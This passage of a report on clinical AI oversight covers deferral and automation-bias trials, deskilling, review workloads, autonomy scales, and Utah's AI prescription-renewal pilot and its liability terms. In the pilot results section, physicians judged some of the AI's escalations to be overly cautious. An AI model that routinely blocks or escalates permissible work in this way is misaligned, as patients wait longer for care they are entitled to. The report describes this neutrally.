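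One cause was that AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some doctors received the transcript outside their preparation time and ended up reviewing the same patient twice. When a trainee was due to see the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the supervising doctor, who might be any of several people that day. A better model would not have solved these problems, because they came from how the transcripts were sent and who received them.

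When clinicians did read the material, they found it helpful in three-quarters of cases and thought it had changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what had been collected. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that, without a controlled comparison, the study can't show whether AMIE improved on the clinic's usual process. The clinic had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study doesn't establish whether guardrailed AMIE's delayed review would be safe with real patients.

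### Is there a formal standard?

Lynn wrote in 2019 that acute care had no settled standards for how AI should communicate its decisions, and called for guidelines on handoffs before hospitals adopted AI. In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues still found no agreed way to oversee AI systems that talk to patients. It is unclear whether any professional body or regulator has since adopted a formal standard for handoffs from AI to clinicians, though existing guidance covers parts of the process.

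The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) recommends that clinicians review alerts, record what they did, correct errors in AI-written summaries, and label records that AI helped to create. It doesn't set a format for alerts or a time limit for responding to them. FDA's 2024 order on sepsis software covers what manufacturers must show with an output but doesn't include a procedure for handing over the case.

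CDS Hooks, a technical standard from the health data organisation HL7, comes closer in some ways. It specifies how decision-support software sends advice to a record system. Each message has a one-line summary, an urgency level, a source and optional suggested actions. The standard also covers much of the return path, because the record system can report whether the clinician accepted or overrode the advice, and why. But it has no dedicated fields for missing data, uncertainty, a named recipient or a deadline, so two compliant products could send messages of very different value.

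A hospital can fill these gaps by listing its required fields in the purchase contract and testing the messages before the tool goes live. The hospital could show 20 sample messages to nurses who don't know the patients and ask what they would do, how soon, and what they would check first. If their answers to a message differ widely, that message needs rewriting.

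## How well do clinicians decide once a case reaches them?

Even if a hospital defers the right cases and sends them with all the information a clinician needs, the clinician may still decide badly. Most research on deferral, including Google's simulation of CoDoC, assumes without testing that clinicians decide deferred cases just as they would without an algorithm.

### What clinicians do when the model abstains

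Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in the 2023 trial of biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the lung disease COPD, any combination of them, or none. Clinicians therefore made three treatment decisions per patient: whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

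Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw a version that withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A clinician in this group might see scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

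The table shows what happened on the conditions that the model mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who didn't need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more did not receive it than when clinicians worked without AI. This rise was significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not, so researchers who reported only accuracy might have concluded that the usual assumption was roughly right. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in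 respiratory failure.

A hospital that puts the miss rate from unaided work into the cost rule for deferral could therefore send clinicians too many cases.

Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the check at the start. They may also have given more weight to conditions with a visible score, because those came to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, the clinician already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look hard for another.

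Deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier wildlife conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite. Participants in that experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so the problem may come from showing only part. A product team could test a version that hides all three scores whenever it withholds one, although this would also hide some correct predictions.

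Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool at work, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The survey asked only whether people had ever "interacted with a clinical decision support tool", which could mean anything from a drug-interaction alert to an image reader. The result is therefore weak evidence that experience with AI protects clinicians.

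The experiment has other limits. Clinicians answered online, typically in about 20 minutes, with no real patient at risk. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real product has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would show more wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. Because the cases without AI always came first, fatigue could account for some of the later misses. However, clinicians did not give fewer unnecessary treatments in the later cases, as they would have if tiredness had made them order less.

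### When the advice is wrong

Abstention can help only with errors that the system detects. Undetected errors reach the clinician as ordinary advice, and how much harm they do then depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to write prompts and critically evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

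Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional and that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

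Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

People may not notice when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students who had not yet started clinical placements diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the change was an improvement. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking staff whether a tool helps them.

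Seniority offers some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in breast imaging in which residents at the more senior of two training levels had much lower odds of this bias, though the analysis covered only about 20 residents.

Sánchez describes an older and more worrying experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

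These experiments include far more errors than a good product would make. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve of those 120 met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 10% of the model's errors and 0.2% of all observations.

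Total harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often clinicians then follow it. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians follow it in 10% of those cases, two patients in 1,000 are affected. If they follow it in 60%, the same tool's errors affect 12 in 1,000. A hospital needs to measure both rates, and it can measure the second only by studying its own staff.

### Does using AI erode unaided skill?

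Clinicians who use AI every day may also become worse at working without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026).

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using software that highlights possible growths in late 2021. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done before the software was introduced with later ones done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’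 tumor detection skills, study finds*. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or in how busy the centres were. The whole study covered only about six months, and doctors with this much experience seem unlikely to lose a skill so quickly. A change in how they paid attention is more plausible and might be easier to reverse.

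The journal published three letters about the study in December 2025. In one, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when AI was on. They suggest that doctors wait for the software's marks when they should be searching systematically.

In another letter, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise part of a task less when a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori were more cautious than in the interview, describing the study as hypothesis-generating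 and calling for better studies to determine whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

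| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the software was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but the trial didn't show that they had learned anything lasting from it.

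This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range is from about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in the Polish study, to about 31%, a rise. Like that study, the trial had no group of doctors who never used the software. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors also didn't find more polyps with the software on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

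With deferral, clinicians receive the cases that the algorithm can't handle, so the hospital still needs them to be good at those cases without the algorithm's help. Other skills aren't worth saving, because technology has removed the need for them. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth, told a conference that he had once worried about younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, who did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to (Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

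### When approval becomes routine

Clinicians often have to check a large number of AI outputs, such as draft replies to patients' messages, and most of them are fine. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) describe a health system in which some drafts are too reassuring or miss signs that a patient needs urgent care. Individual doctors will catch some of these errors, but Pan, Liu and Liu argue that safe use also depends on monitoring by the organisation.

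Suppose a doctor has 60 drafts to check in a day, and three contain a serious error. A careful review takes three minutes per draft, or three hours in total, but the clinic allows only one hour, or one minute per draft. A doctor who signs everything will still be right about 57 of the 60, or 95%. A careful doctor who catches all three errors will also approve 95% of the drafts, if the others need no changes. A manager therefore can't tell from a high approval rate whether the doctor is reviewing carefully. If half of the errors get through, about 30 reach patients in 20 working days.

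Little direct evidence exists on how the quality of review changes with volume. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, of which only 11 covered administrative work and documentation. All 11 required a person to review and sign off the AI's output, but only four checked the quality of the output against a known correct answer. Other studies in the review reported that frequent false alarms added to the work of checking. More time alone may not be enough, since physicians' edits in the guardrailed AMIE experiment made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

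### Which remedies work?

Few remedies have been properly tested, but one that has is a warning about the reliability of each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

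The result is promising, but physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may detect an inserted error more easily than one they would all make. If every model learned from the same outdated guideline, for instance, a wrong answer could get a green light, which would make it more convincing.

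Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice is popular but has weaker support. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians recorded their own answers first but still changed 23 right ones to wrong ones after seeing the advice. They might have changed more if they hadn't recorded their answers first.

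Recording clinicians' first answers also lets the hospital count how often they drop a correct judgement, which it couldn't otherwise do. It might also help when the model withholds some predictions. If clinicians had to decide about pneumonia, heart failure and COPD before seeing which predictions were missing, the gaps couldn't influence their first judgement. The extra step takes time, so it makes most sense where a mistake would do serious harm.

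Jabbour and colleagues tested only one version of the abstention message, though the wording is easy to change. "The model defers to you" leaves it unclear what a busy clinician should do next. A clearer message might be "No prediction for pneumonia. It may still be present. Please assess for it." But clinicians in the experiment had already confirmed that they understood this, so better wording may not solve the problem. A team could compare two or three messages on past cases and count the missed treatments with each.

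Clinicians probably need training in which they judge a case, see the AI's advice and then learn the correct answer. Jabbour and colleagues cite research in which people learned through experience how far to trust an AI's stated confidence. Ordinary clinical work rarely provides this feedback, because the outcome may take weeks to emerge and another team may see it. Hospitals can train clinicians on past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the tool was wrong and some in which it abstained. None of the trials described here tested such training, so hospitals that introduce it should measure performance before and after.

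To limit the load on reviewers, Pan and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the risk. Easily reversed tasks would get a brief check. For decisions that could cause serious or permanent harm, the physician would have to reason independently and write a specific justification, in a form designed to discourage stock phrases. Compulsory pauses would apply only to high-risk decisions. The hospital would also track how often staff override the tool or bypass the safeguards. These proposals are sensible but have not been tested.

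A hospital can use its own figures to set a rough cap on how many drafts a doctor reviews. If careful review takes three minutes and a doctor has one hour, the cap is 20. The other 40 drafts in the earlier example need more staff time, or the software shouldn't produce them. A hospital can also reduce review according to risk, as in the MASAI screening trial, where most mammograms had only one radiologist each, but it needs to measure missed cases the way that trial did.

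To preserve unaided skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI turned off, during routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The conflicting colonoscopy results don't yet justify withholding a useful tool from many patients so that clinicians can practice, but simulation allows practice without withholding it. Separate audits are easier to justify, particularly in specialties such as endoscopy that already record detection rates.

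The most direct way to check reviewers is to plant known errors among their cases and count how many they catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The trials of automation bias used the same method to measure reliance, so it works as a test. But those trials don't show that regular testing makes clinicians more alert.

A small audit can give a misleading catch rate. If a doctor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. A department should therefore pool results across its staff before judging the process, and be very cautious about judging any one doctor. It should plant errors like those the tool makes, such as an omitted allergy or an outdated dose, in copies of records or fictitious patients' files. It should also block any message or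 prescription in the test from being sent or filled if the reviewer approves it.

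## Who may authorise an action, and who answers for an error?

A hospital has to decide which of an AI tool's actions need a reviewer, and it must be clear who compensates the patient when an error gets through. Both answers depend on the tool's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a clinician authorising that particular case. If one program suggests a blood thinner and another orders it, the second can harm a patient before anyone has looked at the case, even if both run on the same model.

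### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Finds a patient's last three kidney tests |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a lower dose because kidney function has fallen |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order for the lower dose, which goes out when a doctor approves it |
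| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure for months, choosing tests, drugs and doses as things change |

Liu and Liu classify each action separately, within its workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The boundaries on either side of A2 matter most in practice.

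At A1, a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to write the order, which means choosing the drug and dose and checking the allergy list. Any of these steps can expose a mistake. At A2, the doctor only has to approve a prepared order, which saves time but removes several chances to notice an error. Liu and Liu therefore want the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Approving 30 orders with one button wouldn't qualify, nor would sending an order automatically unless the doctor stops it.

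At A3, nobody approves the case before the software acts. Suppose a program issues 1,000 prescriptions a day and five of them (0.5%) contain a serious error. If doctors review every prescription first and catch 70% of the errors, one or two wrong prescriptions a day reach patients. If the program sends everything and doctors check a random 10% afterwards, all five errors reach patients, and the doctors find about one every three days. Later checks can reveal that a program is getting worse, but they protect few patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, instead of adding a nominal review at the end.

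Liu and Liu also propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" sets out the local evidence for giving it that authority and the risks that remain. If a condition is no longer met, the software loses some or all of its authority. For example, a program that adjusts doses could stop doing so whenever its connection to the laboratory goes down.

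### Three tools on the scale

A sepsis flag that prompts a nurse to check a patient is A1. If the same software also drafts an order for blood cultures and antibiotics, that action is A2. Nahass and colleagues studied an alert that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team, which is A3 because no one approved the individual calls.

IDx-DR, the eye test, is harder to classify. It seems to fit A3 because it issues results without a doctor's review, within strict limits on who may take the test. But office staff make the referral, and an eye specialist examines the patient before any treatment, so one could argue that the test only advises.

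The third tool is Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. As long as a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, the system is at A2. When the company drops that step, the same software moves to A3.

Disagreements like the one over IDx-DR could be common, because nobody has tested the scale. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether people agree on the levels, how much work the scheme creates and whether it affects care. They also stress that a tool doesn't need to move up the scale and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

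Several rival schemes number their levels differently. Pan and colleagues sort tasks into four tiers by risk, how easily someone can verify the output, urgency and the need for a doctor's judgement. Their tier 0 is for tasks that a hospital should never delegate, whereas A0 is the least autonomous use of AI. Readers could therefore badly misread a policy that refers to "level 0" without naming the scheme. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has one more level than Liu and Liu's scale. It treats clinical risk as partly separate from autonomy, which makes sense because a program that automatically books a routine check-up is more autonomous than one that suggests surgery, but can do less harm.

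### How Utah's pilot works

Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, and announced it on 6 January 2026. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the US in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. The programme operates in a regulatory sandbox, which lets the state set aside certain rules while a company tests a product. State and federal laws don't normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

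A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4. If a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug, the system can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs. A May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says about 190, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 191. The differences are small, and the list can change. In its memo, the Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and other drugs of its type.

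In phase one, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Stanford Law School reports that this review covers the first 250 patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both apply that limit to each group of drugs. A limit for each group fits the pilot's pace better. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. With a limit of 250 patients overall, the pilot would probably have left phase one much sooner.

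Accounts of phase two also differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians will review the next 1,000 requests in each group after the system has acted, while Fierce Healthcare and Dinsmore describe a check of about 10%. Suppose one renewal in 200 is unsafe. If physicians check 100 out of 1,000, they have a 61% chance of finding no unsafe renewals. If they check all 1,000 carefully, that chance is below 1%. In phase three, the company will check only random samples.

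Physicians were still approving each renewal in about August, according to Fierce Healthcare, which gives the latest clear account of the pilot's status. A month earlier, the company had expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). It is unclear whether physicians have since stopped approving each renewal for any group of drugs.

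### What the software can't see

The system has to pass a request to a physician when it detects clinical uncertainty. In May the Office proposed stricter rules for drugs that members of the state's pharmacy and medicine boards had worried about. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, for example, the system would ask the patient about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, the request would go to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.

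These rules depend on what patients report and on the information the system receives. As Jaiswal and colleagues write in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted in Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Office's memo compares a full health record with the pharmacy dispensing record, which shows what a patient has collected but not her blood pressure, test results or new diagnoses.

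The Office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free video appointment, before a renewal. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to choose one of these and would record the reasons of those who decline. It argued that many ordinary renewals are also made with little information. A Utah pharmacist can already give a 30-day emergency supply of many drugs without contacting the prescriber, and doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

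Those are good reasons to compare the system with real rather than ideal care. But the Office also concedes that test results over time matter most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's target. Its recommendation relies on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes requiring recent blood tests for two blood thinners, an anti-clotting drug and a diuretic on the list. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, also need blood tests for safe use. If those drugs stay on the list, the case for requiring the record is stronger than the Office acknowledges.

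### The first five months of results

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* look like this:

| System's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician did not fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72%) | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
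| Escalate to a physician (28%) | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 found the escalation overly cautious |

The company has also publicised 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is higher than 91% because a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and the 97% counts every renewal that either of them accepted. In the table, the second physician would have accepted about 43 of the 65 doubtful renewals, leaving 22 that neither accepted.

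This method can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. If a second physician had objected to 5% of those, both would have agreed with the system on about 86% of its recommendations. The 91% is the better figure to quote, though it is also a weak measure of safety.

Physicians working for Doctronic judged whether each renewal was appropriate using the information the system had gathered. If a recent kidney test was missing, the system and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Automation bias could also have raised agreement if the physicians saw the system's recommendation before forming their own view. The percentages don't measure how patients fared or how often physicians would agree with a colleague's ordinary renewals.

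Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That could also increase the number of renewals a physician had doubts about, which was 65. The state's Office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Later data, which Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah public radio station KUER, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests up to September, or about a quarter. This is well below the 72%, probably because the two figures measure different things. The 2,317 may include requests that patients abandoned or that involved ineligible drugs.

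Stanford Law School reported in March that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The rate can't be calculated without the total number reviewed; it would be 2.2% for 600 renewals and 6.5% for 200. The company's claim of no adverse events could still be true, because in phase one a physician can stop an unsafe renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

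A more informative evaluation would give physicians the full medical record and hide the AI's recommendation until they had made their own. It would also follow patients for at least the length of the renewal and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

### Doctors object, and the state widens the experiment

Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. Licensed clinicians helped narrow the drug list before launch. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes terms requiring Doctronic to share performance benchmarks with the state's medical board. But the head of Utah's medical licensing board says its members learned of the programme from the news.

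Eleven board members then asked the state to halt it. Perrone dates their letter to March, but Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) gives 20 April, and TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare also say April. The Office replied that physicians were checking every recommendation and that the system could not start new prescriptions. The Office has since set up a working group with the board.

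In October, Utah authorised Nolla Health to pilot AI that issues first prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI may not do. The pilot includes prescriptions for acne and will start in three stages (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). The state has also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor expands a tool after approval with less scrutiny than the original received. Nolla has a separate agreement, so this is a different process, but it shows how quickly a state can go beyond the limits of its first pilot.

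### Who should answer for an error?

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to a licensing board or bring a malpractice claim, arguing that the care fell below the accepted standard. When an automated system makes the same error, responsibility could fall on the developer, the physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or even the patient who accepted the terms of service.

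Many clinicians and patient advocates want a licensed person to keep the final say. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asks that every diagnosis, prescription and treatment recommendation remain attributable to a clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. It also objects that clinicians stay liable while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse welcomed the idea of software coordinating the next steps in care but would want to know what it had done.

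In a statement against calling AI "doctor", the American Medical Association distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Its governance framework would require evidence before AI is given clinical authority, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes another framework, which proposes how to divide responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures.

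Provider groups told the FDA in 2026 that developers should answer for how generative AI devices perform. Doctors can consistently support this and still want the final say, if they answer for their own judgement and developers answer for defects that doctors can't see. The position is harder to defend if doctors want a veto over every output but no responsibility for using an output badly.

Developers often use contracts to limit their liability. Under the terms that Utah's Office reviewed in May, Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a claimant can recover at most $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 a renewal, that usually means $200. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot, because the company is in effect exercising clinical judgement. The article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published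 at the end of August, still describes terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies.

At the other extreme, a company could accept the duties of a provider in return for a licence. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a model state law on these lines, written by the Cicero Institute, a policy group. A company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human professional. A patient's reliance on the service would create a provider–patient relationship, so an injured patient would have someone to sue. But if the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get its provisional licence by swearing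 that it met the requirements. A short-staffed agency could therefore license systems that nobody had examined. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

The 2024 guidelines from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, focused on doctors' use of AI. Doctors were accountable for how they used it and for the results, and were to use it only to supplement their own decisions, according to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). In 2026 an FSMB workgroup also considered the risks of AI that may be practising medicine with little or no supervision, according to a document from the New York State Education Department (2026).

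In December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services themselves, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. It wants these tools held to doctor-level standards, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). The recommendations have no force until state boards adopt them. Boards mainly license individuals, so some may also need new legislation before they can discipline a software company.

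### Does a clinician's signature settle it?

A common approach is to hold the clinician who signs off an AI's output responsible for it, but this works only if the clinician had a real chance to find the error. For example, if a doctor approves an AI-prepared renewal of apixaban for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient has a serious bleed, the doctor should answer for the error only if they had a real chance to notice it before approving.

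| What the doctor had | Could the doctor have found the error? | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The latest kidney test at the top of the screen and three minutes to review | Yes | The doctor |
| No kidney test, because the software never retrieved it from another hospital | Not from the screen | Whoever chose to run the tool without that record |
| The test on the fourth tab and 40 seconds per case | In principle | The organisation that set the workload, perhaps with the doctor |

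The signature looks the same in all three cases. In the second, a careful doctor could have refused to approve the renewal without a kidney test, so the doctor may still bear some responsibility. But if the company expects its doctors to approve renewals without tests, it has made much of that decision for them.

Utah's pilot resembles the second case more than the third. Even if all 2,317 requests had gone to a physician, there would have been only eight or nine a day across the company, so missing information is probably a bigger weakness than lack of time. At a much higher volume, both could be problems.

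A draft law that Utah's Office posted on 24 November 2026 tries to define a real check. It would require a licensed professional to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

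- reviewing some outputs and letting the rest through unseen
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- making sure the software worked, or that someone filled in the paperwork, without judging the output
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The draft sorts tools into three classes. An assistive tool takes no clinical action until a clinician decides, and this class covers A0 to A2. A directive tool acts before a clinician's review, under an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous tool diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and integrated autonomous tools could operate only in the state's sandbox, so Doctronic would have to stay there once it stopped getting approval for each renewal. Even in phase one, a physician's review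 may not be meaningful if the physician can't see a necessary blood test.

Under the draft, a clinician who acts on a wrong output from an assistive tool is presumed to have met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable professional would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

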